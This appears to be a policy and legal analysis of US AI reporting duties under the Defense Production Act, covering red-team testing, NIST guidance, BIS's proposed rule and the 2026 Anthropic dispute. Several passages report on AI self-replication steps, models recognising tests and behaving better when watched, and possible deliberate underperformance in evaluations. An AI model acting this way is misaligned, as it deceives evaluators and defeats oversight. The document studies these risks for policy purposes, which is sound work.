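These tests try to measure uplift, the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could already do. The most direct method is a controlled study. Suppose 40 people with no laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that takes the same skills as making a pathogen. Of the 20 who have only the internet, 3 succeed, compared with 9 of the 20 who also have the model. The success rate rises from 15% to 45%, an uplift of 30 percentage points, although chance could explain the difference in so small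 a group.

Such studies are slow and expensive, so developers often start with written questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the government's testing centre. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might serve a harmful purpose. Scores like these indicate what a model knows, but are weaker evidence of uplift than a study with human participants. The interim list did not mention chemical weapons, so DualChem would have fallen outside it.

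A model's poor results in red-team tests can be more informative than good ones. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a model that can't help with one of the hardest probably can't guide a novice through all of them, while one that can may still fail at the others.

Tests on software vulnerabilities cover two skills, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of it). In a common format, "capture the flag", evaluators hide a string of characters on a computer. The model succeeds only if it breaks in and retrieves the string, so grading is simple. The Safety Institute uses these results mainly to compare models and regards successful attacks on real software as more direct evidence of danger. A company that tested only one skill could miss much of a model's danger. Testing only for flaw-finding, for instance, would have missed the main danger of Mythos Preview, which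 was its skill at building exploits.

The third subject, "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", is very broad. Read literally, it covers a model that books a restaurant table as well as one that opens a dam. The drafters probably meant models that act through other software or machines, rather than political influence, because the voluntary commitments of July 2023 had listed tool use and the control of physical systems. To test this, evaluators give the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a drone's controls, and check what it changed. They often use a simulation to avoid real harm, since a model tested on a real bank's systems could move customers' money.

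A self-replicating model could copy its weights to another computer and run there without its developer's permission. Testers usually divide this into steps: obtaining the weights, getting access to a suitable computer, starting the copy and keeping it running. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had found early versions of the model ineffective at replicating themselves. Two years later, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests. By then, leading models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably.

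The interim list omits deception, although section 3(k) gives evading human control through deception as an example of danger. Under the interim rule, a company that found its model lying to testers had no clear duty to report this unless the lying occurred in a test on one of the four subjects.

### Results without a duty to test

Item C required companies to report test results, but section 4.2 did not require them to run any tests. Suppose two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a large general model above the computation threshold. Alder spends six months testing its model on all four subjects. Birch checks only that its chatbot is accurate and polite. The table shows what each would have had to report under the interim rule.

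| Subject of the report | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Training, weights and security (items A and B) | Full answers | Full answers |
| Biological weapons | Uplift of 30 percentage points, cut to 5 by a new filter | No results |
| Software vulnerabilities | 12 working exploits in 500 attempts | No results |
| Influencing events | The model made unauthorised payments in a simulated bank | No results |
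| Self-replication | The model copied itself to a second machine but could not pay to keep it running | No results |
| Safety measures | The filter and the evidence that it works | Training to refuse dangerous requests, with no evidence that it works |

Both companies, Alder and Birch, would have complied with the rule. An official who compared their reports might conclude that Alder's model was more dangerous, even though Birch's could be just as dangerous or worse. The rule also set no minimum for the quality of testing, so it treated six months of testing the same as a single afternoon's.

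A duty to report red-team results can discourage testing, because a company that runs no tests has no bad results to report. The incentive was probably weak here. The reports went to officials rather than the public, a bad result carried no penalty under section 4.2, and the largest developers had already promised to red-team their models. Officials would also have had reason to ask questions if a company known to be training a very large model left the answer blank. But the order did not expressly require Birch to state that it had run no tests, and it gave officials no power to order any.

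NIST's guidance could have narrowed the duty to report red-team results. The interim rule covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four subjects, but the permanent rule covered tests based on NIST's guidance, which was voluntary. If Alder had kept using its own methods after the guidance appeared, it could have argued that it no longer had results to report.

BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 would have removed this problem. Its text in the Federal Register covers results from "relevant" red-team testing and mentions neither NIST nor the four subjects. It also adds an open category for other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security. Reliability mattered to BIS partly because an unpredictable model in military equipment could cause fatal accidents. Under the open category, BIS could have asked Birch whether it had tested its model and,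 if not, why, but it could not have required Birch to run tests.

### NIST's draft guidance

NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write the guidance. That month the Safety Institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described it as a 27-page response to the order's request, with comments open until 9 September. The second draft came out on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. It added two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse, according to FR Tracker's copy of the official notice.

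The second draft sets seven objectives for developers. They should identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they have done. The draft sets no pass mark and states that its practices may not suit every case.

The Safety Institute recommends starting measurement with cheap, automated tests. If these clearly show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer can stop. Otherwise, it should move on to more precise and expensive tests. Evaluators should also try to get the best performance out of the model by adjusting their prompts, adding software tools or training it further. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks on its first attempt, but 50% with the right tools and twenty attempts at each. A determined attacker would use the tools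 and the extra attempts, so a report that gave only the 10% figure would understate what the attacker could do with the model.

The draft recommends that developers then test the safeguards with a red team that has relevant expertise, is independent of the developer and has no incentive to fail. Its members should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should consider waiving its terms of service so that members face no legal risk. If real attackers would have more time or money, the developer can compensate by making the red team's task easier, for example by splitting it into parts.

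Item C did not specify how much detail a company had to give about its tests. The draft suggests recording each red team's goal, expertise, time, resources and level of access to the model, along with how far it succeeded. A finding of no serious misuse, for example, is weak evidence if the testers had only two days and no biologist on the team. Including these details would have made reports from different companies much easier to compare.

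The draft covers only deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harm. It could help a developer test whether a criminal could use a model to spread malicious software, but it does not cover a model that copies itself without a malicious user. The two appendices match the first two subjects on the interim list, and the other two subjects have no appendix.

The draft also describes testing methods as immature. Imitating an attacker realistically can be dangerous or unethical, few companies employ experts on biological weapons, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. For chemical and biological risks, the Safety Institute therefore suggested that government agencies describe likely attackers and that companies contribute their technical understanding of their models.

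NIST accepted comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025 (NIST, 2025), almost eight weeks after the revocation. It does not appear to have issued a final version. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), a company blog post updated in March 2026, describes the guide as still active in August 2025, but this is weak evidence of its current status.

The interim list therefore probably remained in force until the order ended. BIS named the same four subjects when it explained its proposed rule in September 2024, two months after the first draft appeared, and a draft open for comment is a poor basis for a legal duty. A company could still have argued that the first draft counted as "guidance", since the order did not use the word "final".

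### Testing by agreement

Under item C, officials would have seen only what companies reported about their own models. The Safety Institute also arranged to test models itself. It announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. These agreements outlasted the order, and by May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

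NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators could measure a model's abilities without having to get past its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A company's own report could not easily match this, because its staff may not know what intelligence agencies know about likely attackers.

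One clear advantage of Item C over the agreements was that it was compulsory. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, and Birch probably would. Using both would have been better than relying on either alone, since officials could have checked a company's reported results against their own tests of the same model.

The centre, now called CAISI, still tests models and develops methods. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, without needing the developer's agreement. It also sought comments until the end of March on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests. The draft acknowledges that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on classified tests of cyber capabilities.

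Outsiders now learn much less about the results. In June 2026, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, according to ABC News. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

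*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire private external auditors. An auditor with access to Birch's records could at least establish that the company had run no tests.

### System cards and models that recognise tests

Much of the information required under item C now appears in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe the models' abilities, risks and test results. A card for a leading model may be well over a hundred pages long and cover biological, cyber and autonomy tests, as well as subjects that were not on the interim list, such as deception and bias.

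Item C would still have given the government information missing from developers' published cards. Developers normally publish a card when they release a model, but item C covered any developed model, including one the company kept for its own use. A company must also leave some findings out of a public document. If a red team found which step of a weapons procedure a model explained best, publishing that detail would help attackers, but officials could use it to decide which laboratory supplies to control. Developers also choose what goes into their cards, so they can omit a bad result more easily there than in a mandatory report.

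Neither kind of document is reliable if the model behaves differently during tests. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

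A simple calculation shows how far this could distort a report. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluations but in only 5% of real use, the results are:

Measured in tests: 20% × 10% = 2%

In real use: 95% × 10% = 9.5%

The company could honestly report a rate of 2% for a model that misbehaves almost five times as often with its customers.

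The problem is most serious for tests of what a model chooses to do. A strong result on the interim list's cyber subject would still be good evidence of danger, because recognising a test does not give a model the ability to write an exploit. A weak result is less certain, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Evaluators can check for this by training the model further on similar tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, or by studying its internal activity. Item C did not cover how often companies' models had recognised a test, and without that figure an official could not have told whether 2% was reassuring.

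## The legal power used to compel the reports

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the first months of the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that three of the act's parts, called titles, are still in use. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other work, and Title III lets him finance production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the power in section 705 to gather information, which is the only one of these powers the 2023 order used.

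Under Justice Jackson's scheme from the steel seizure case, the legality of the reporting duty depended almost entirely on how far section 705 reached.

### What section 705 allows

The section appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which includes requiring reports, making people keep records, inspecting their books and premises, and taking sworn testimony. The power applies to "any person", including companies without a defence contract. The President has discretion over what information is "necessary or appropriate", but it must help administer or enforce the act.

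BIS relied heavily on a sentence Congress added in 2003. It confirms that the power covers studies of the US industrial base, meaning the companies and factories that could supply national defence.

Section 4.2 of the order used only part of the power. Congress had also authorised inspections of premises, so a President could have sent officials to check how a developer guarded its model weights. But section 705 does not expressly let the government order a company to produce new evidence, such as results from a red-team test it had not planned to run.

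The section also requires the President to issue regulations that limit its use. Before officials demand information, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Safety Institute's testing agreements of August 2024, and testing a model does not reveal who holds copies of its weights. These limits would have weakened any argument by a developer that the agreements already gave the government what it needed. Section 705(d) restricts the disclosure of information companies provide.

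If a company defied a subpoena, a federal district court could order it to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt. BIS sent developers a survey rather than a subpoena, but under section 706 the government can also ask a court to enforce any other requirement of the act. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine alone would hardly deter a large developer, since the maximum is about 0.013% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A court order or prison for an executive was a more serious threat.

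### How the power reached BIS

Section 705 gives the power to the President. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegated it to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS, according to BIS's 2024 notice in the Federal Register. The proposed rule would have added a section on AI to the regulations that govern BIS's regular industry surveys, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

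BIS also had to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets anyone ignore a covered federal questionnaire without penalty if it doesn't display a valid approval number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use its existing approval for industrial surveys, which describes studies of employment, supply chains, finances and similar subjects, with "a few non-standard questions" in some cases. A company could have argued that quarterly questions about biological weapons and self-replication needed an approval of their own.

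Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 left the 2012 delegation in place, and BIS still surveys industry. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations on obstacles to 3D printing for defence. In principle, BIS could send a similar survey to AI developers without a new executive order, as long as the act remains in force.

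### BIS's national-defence argument

BIS had to connect reports about AI models to the purposes of a law on industrial supply. Its argument in the Federal Register runs as follows:

1. The act lets the President ensure that American industry can support national defence, and it treats international competitiveness as part of that ability.
2. Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI.
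3. Dual-use foundation models could make these products more capable, and other countries are trying to adopt them, so American defence suppliers will need them too.
4. The government must therefore know how many companies are developing such models, or have the hardware to do so, in order to decide whether to support more development.
5. It must know whether the models are reliable and secure enough for defence products.
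6. It must also know about their dangerous capabilities, because foreign adversaries or terrorists may use similar models and the defence industry has to prepare.

The fourth step is the strongest. Counting producers and measuring their capacity is an ordinary part of an industry study, and the results could help the government decide whether to offer financial support under Title III. The fifth step is also reasonable, since an army that might buy a product has an interest in whether it fails or an enemy can sabotage it. Together these two steps justify most of the questions about training plans, computing clusters and security.

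The evidence for the second and third steps was weaker. BIS cited uses such as AI-piloted aircraft, sensors and navigation without GPS. These examples show that defence companies used AI, but not that they used the kind of large general models described in section 3(k). BIS wrote only that such models "could" improve military products. That prediction looked better by early 2026, when the Pentagon had a contract for Anthropic's Claude and wanted the model enough to threaten the company over the terms.

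The sixth step is the hardest to justify under the statute. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer provides little information about supply. BIS answered that such results would help it decide whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger, but that connection to supply is rather indirect.

BIS could have made a more direct argument. It quoted only the first sentence of the act's definition of "national defense", which covers military production and homeland security, among other things. The second sentence adds the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress inserted those words in 2003, in the same law that confirmed the power to conduct industry studies. A model that can automatically break into software used by hospitals or power companies threatens critical infrastructure, so on this reading a report on its cyber abilities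 concerns national defense even if no weapons maker buys the model.

BIS's purpose also did not match the order's choice of models. A study of what defence suppliers need would probably include small models they already use, but the order covered models based on their size and potential danger. This suggests that safety was the main purpose and supply was secondary. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the department's stated reason for it was contrived. BIS was in a better position because both the order and the proposed rule openly discussed dangerous capabilities, but a company could still have cited the case.

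### Objections to the use of the act

Two weeks after Biden signed the order, Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, called this use of the Defense Production Act unprecedented and objected that AI was "a reality, not an emergency" (*AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI*, 2023). The second point is politically effective but legally weak, because section 705 of the act does not require an emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security routinely surveys industries in peacetime.

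The foundation's better objection was that regulating AI is a job for Congress. In October 2024 the foundation asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule as an abuse of the act, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AI regulation*. On this view, a law about producing goods such as tanks and steel does not authorise the government to supervise chatbot safety.

Collecting information is different from regulating, and Steptoe notes that the proposed rule would have let BIS gather data but not require any particular safety measure. In practice, though, reporting requirements can still influence what companies do. The firm also advised that companies might choose to review their procedures in response to BIS's questions, since the answers could influence future policy. A company that has to describe its defences against hackers every quarter has some reason to improve them, even if no rule requires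 it to.

An ongoing duty to report is harder to defend. An industry study normally has an end, whereas BIS described its plan as an "ongoing assessment". The proposed rule would also have let BIS ask about matters beyond its listed topics, which fits poorly with the requirement to define an inquiry's scope in advance. BIS could answer that the 2003 sentence is only part of section 705. The older wording allows the President to require reports and record-keeping by regulation, and regulations usually impose continuing duties.

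The Biden administration did not regard the Defense Production Act as a substitute for legislation. Boak (2024) wrote in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was also looking at bills in Congress when reporting began in January 2024. Congress then left the power in place and neither endorsed nor forbade its use on AI developers. Courts usually hesitate to read much into such silence.

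*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes the broader criticism that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn the act into a general tool for economic intervention. Grabow mainly objects to subsidies for favoured industries, and that objection applies less to a request for information, which costs taxpayers little and does not favour one company over another. But his point about national defence does identify a weakness in BIS's argument. If a product counts as a defence matter because defence suppliers may one day need it, almost any important technology qualifies.

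### How the Supreme Court's recent doctrines might apply

A company that challenged the reports would probably have invoked the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

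The company would first have had to show that the reporting duty was a major question. BIS expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. It thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, which comes to about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one employee. That is a small burden for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The company could reply that the political importance of continuing federal oversight of advanced AI matters more than the amount of paperwork. Even so, section 705 expressly gives the power to require reports, so the major questions doctrine would probably have been a better argument against a ban or a licensing scheme.

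Another obstacle for BIS was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024, less than three months before the proposed rule. For forty years, federal courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A judge would therefore not have had to defer to BIS on whether the safety of AI models falls within the act's definition of national defence.

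*Loper Bright* would still have left the government some freedom. The court recognised that Congress can expressly give officials discretion, and that judges then check that the officials stay within its limits. Section 705 gives such discretion by letting the President decide what information is necessary or appropriate. BIS would have had to prove that its inquiry served the act, but a judge should then have given it considerable freedom to choose the questions.

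The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that parts of a California law probably violated the amendment. The law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. BIS, by contrast, mostly wanted facts, such as the location of a computing cluster or the number of exploits a model wrote in a test, and the reports would have gone to officials in confidence. Questions about a developer's "safety objectives" come closer to asking for an opinion, so a challenge to them would have been more likely to succeed.

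Rozenshtein raises the First Amendment in discussing a demand much more intrusive than a reporting requirement, that a company retrain its model to remove restrictions the company believes in. He calls the law on that point unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

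### Records requests, but no court ruling

No court decided whether section 705 authorised the reporting duty. In the lawsuit that came closest, Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued the Commerce Department and NIST in January 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. The foundation's *Complaint* (2024) sought documents on how the agencies were carrying out the order, after two requests in November 2023. It did not ask for a ruling on section 705, so companies would still have had to file their reports if the foundation had won.

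A direct challenge would most likely have come from a company that had to report. The largest developers had little reason to sue, because they had already promised the White House that they would test their models and protect unreleased weights, and they had an interest in good relations with the government. Trump's revocation of the order then removed the practical reason for a lawsuit.

No court ruled on this use of the power, but on the statute's text the government had the better case for at least a one-off survey of models, computing clusters and security. Its case was weaker for permanent quarterly reporting, and weakest for reporting on dangers with no clear connection to defence supply or critical infrastructure.

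### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

The next dispute between the government and an AI developer over the act concerned Title I. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use.

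Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind and called this an "enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. The government regularly uses Title I to put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. It can also require a company to accept a contract and can allocate goods and services on conditions it chooses, but presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

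The strength of the government's position depended on what it demanded. If it wanted the same Claude model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale for an existing product. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the act's allocation language arguably favoured the government. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude would look much more like an order for a new product, and the act does not clearly require companies to make products they do not normally supply.

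Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the act did not cover AI at all, although a precedent for collecting reports does not justify every other demand. Rozenshtein points out that Republicans had called the reporting requirements "overreach", yet a Republican administration was now threatening something far more coercive. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee that Congress had passed the act to mobilise resources in emergencies, not to "extort American companies".

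When the deadline came, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. He also threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. The dispute therefore did not test the act.

In September 2026, Trump said the government already had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) identified the Defense Production Act as one of the laws Trump had in mind and reported experts' warnings that such tools were untested against the most advanced models. The Trump administration has not revived compulsory reporting, and its framework for testing advanced models is voluntary.

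### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, usually without a gap, but it lapsed in October and November 2025. A November law then extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defence authorisation law, passed in December, extended it again to 30 September 2026.

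Congress next extended the act through a stopgap spending law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the spending bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that it became law in early September. The act now expires on 11 December 2026.

H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the Defense Production Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, which would make a threat like Hegseth's harder to carry out. It would keep the power to compel information and raise the maximum fine for refusing to comply from $10,000 to $100,000. It would forbid using that power to collect sensitive personal information, but this would hardly affect reports about AI models. As of August, the Senate had no companion bill.

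If Congress misses the December deadline, the status of section 705 will be unclear. The section is not among the few provisions exempt from the expiry date, but its text gives the President the power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Those words would have no effect if the power ended with the rest of the act, so the government could argue that it lasts until December 2028. A company could answer that information is hardly necessary to administer a law whose main powers have expired. Expiry would not protect a company that had already broken the law, because section 706 allows prosecutions for earlier offences to continue.

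## From survey to proposed rule to revocation

To carry out section 4.2(a), the Commerce Department's BIS sent a single survey to AI developers in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have made reporting permanent, but the rule never took effect.

### The 2024 survey

BIS sent the survey to developers on 26 January 2024 but did not name them. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order, had found no public list of the companies by 31 May.

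On the day the survey went out, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a public event that companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers "now must share" this information and must also report large computing clusters, but it did not mention a survey. The law firm Mayer Brown connected the survey to these requirements in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, but only after BIS published its proposed rule in September.

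Raimondo described a continuing duty, but companies normally answer a survey once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called this one a "pilot survey". Under the proposed rule, companies would have reported any changes since they answered it, which suggests that nobody had required updates in the meantime. A company that finalized plans for a very large model in June 2024 may therefore have had nothing to file, although the order called for information "on an ongoing basis".

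The best public evidence about the questions is SIIA's *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a comment on the proposed rule from the Software & Information Industry Association. The association wanted BIS to revise its questionnaire, and its requests imply that the survey had asked about:

- models' scores on benchmarks of general performance;
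- tests for dangerous capabilities;
- pauses in developing or releasing a model;
- the part that outside evaluators play in a company's decisions.

SIIA objected that benchmark scores are imperfect and can be gamed, and that many safeguards belong partly in the application built around a model. It also thought outside evaluators could rarely judge whether a model was fit for release. It asked for more room to explain such points in open-ended answers.

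The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), dated 30 October, the order's first anniversary, says that companies had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) contains the same sentence. Neither document gives the number of companies, states that every recipient answered in full, or mentions the ownership and protection of model weights, which the order also required companies to report.

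The red-team results are slightly puzzling because, according to BIS, hardly any finished models exceeded the computation threshold. Companies may have sent results for unreleased models or for smaller ones. If they sent results for smaller models, they reported more than the order's interim conditions required.

The results would also have been hard to compare. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests* noted that companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. Yet in a January interview carried in the article, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release and that companies had to "meet that bar".

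### The quarterly procedure

BIS published the proposed rule in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. The procedure had five parts:

1. A company emails BIS a notice each quarter if it is carrying out, or plans within six months to carry out, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same applies if it is acquiring or developing a computing cluster above the threshold. Notices are due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.
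2. BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer them all.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a corrected version, and another 14 each time BIS finds a gap.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days but may ask for more time.
5. Once the company has no such activity to report, it confirms this in each of the next seven quarters and can then stop.

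The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions or review the answers.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025. Cedar, an imaginary developer, plans a single training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, from 1 August to 30 November. The dates on which BIS writes to Cedar are invented, and the other dates follow from the rule.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Cedar sends its first notice, which must include plans up to 15 October |
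| 22 April | BIS sends questions |
| 22 May | Last day for Cedar to answer |
| 29 May | BIS tells Cedar that it left out who will hold the weights |
| 12 June | Last day for corrected answers |
| 18 June | BIS asks Cedar to clarify how it protects its training data |
| 25 June | Last day to clarify, unless BIS allows more time |
| 15 July | Second notice, because the run is still planned |
| 15 October | Third notice, because the run is under way |
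| 15 January 2026 | Fourth notice, covering the quarter in which the run ended |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Seven quarterly statements that Cedar has no such activity |

Cedar would file on eleven quarterly dates for one four-month run, and BIS would send questions after each of the four notices. A leading developer would probably never reach the final stage, because each new plan for a large run would restart the count.

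The six-month horizon gave BIS early warning only if a company's plans were firm by the filing date. A company with a cluster at the order's speed threshold could decide after 15 April on a run of just over 10^26 operations, start it on 20 April, and finish around the end of May. BIS would first hear of the run on 15 July.

In its explanation of the proposed rule, BIS said that "covered U.S. persons" with nothing to report would have to confirm that by email every quarter. Since the term includes every American citizen, this requirement would have applied to several hundred million people. The rule's text was narrower and required such confirmations only from those who had already filed a notice.

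### Where the rule departed from the order

BIS's proposed rule raised the network condition for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-site requirement. A less obvious change in wording could have mattered more. The order covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, but the rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, so an owner whose cluster was complete before the rule took effect could have argued that it had nothing to report.

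The order required "companies" to report on their models, and BIS defined the word to include universities, research centres and any other organised group of people. This broad definition made less difference than it seems to, because the rule's main clause applied to "covered U.S. persons", who could be organisations or individuals. In practice, the definition would have affected only research groups that could buy or borrow enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations.

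BIS planned a separate survey on models trained mainly on biological sequences but gave no date for it. Evo 2 and ESM3 exceeded the order's lower threshold for such models but were far below the general one, so the proposed rule alone would not have required their developers to report them.

The order listed three subjects for developers' reports, and BIS added a fourth, the open category of "other information." In its notice, BIS wrongly presented this category as a requirement of section 4.2. A later paragraph refers to only three obligations, so BIS may have added the fourth late in the drafting. The rule did not limit BIS to the four subjects, so BIS could have asked a developer about its safety staff, its customers or its reasons for cancelling a release, none of which the order mentions.

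### Industry comments on burden and frequency

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the AI reports would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. That is about 30 times the 11 hours an ordinary BIS industry survey takes a company on average, according to *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 BIS filing for the White House budget office.

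Three trade associations thought the estimate was still too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) said that reporting would require a company's lawyers and the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing. SIIA and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) also expected the work to take much longer. None of the three gave its own figure. The Chamber called 333 hours the maximum for each company, but that figure divides the total among 15 companies and would be higher if fewer had to report.

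Even if the estimate was far too low, the reports would probably not have been expensive for these companies. The 2025 filing values respondents' time at $57.78 an hour, a federal salary rate, so 5,000 hours would cost about $289,000. If the work took ten times as long and the staff cost ten times as much, the total would be about $29 million a year, or $1.9 million for each of 15 companies. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The more serious burden would have been the time taken from specialists who are hard to replace, including those who test models for dangerous capabilities.

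All three associations wanted fewer reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for one a year, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted one every six months. CCIA also wanted 60 days, instead of 30, to answer BIS's questions. Annual notices would have left gaps, because each notice covered only the next six months of plans. A notice on 15 April 2025 would have covered plans only until 15 October, so a training run that began in November could have ended before the next notice. BIS could have asked for a year of plans, but companies are less sure of their plans that far ahead.

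The associations made a better point about repetition. The Chamber asked whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter, and CCIA proposed that a company with no new developments simply confirm that its model or cluster was still in operation. In its explanation of the rule, BIS promised something similar, a short message for companies with no changes, but the text of the rule did not provide for it. A company could file a short statement only if it had no reportable activity, so Cedar could not truthfully have filed one in the middle of its training run.

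SIIA asked BIS to collect only what was critical to national security, and warned that too much material would overwhelm the officials reading it. CCIA found the definition of training unclear and wanted a list of activities that did not count as training. Both supported a method for counting training computation that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on after the 2024 survey. Without a common method, two companies could report different totals for identical runs. But BIS would have needed to check that a method written by the companies included all the work officials wanted to count.

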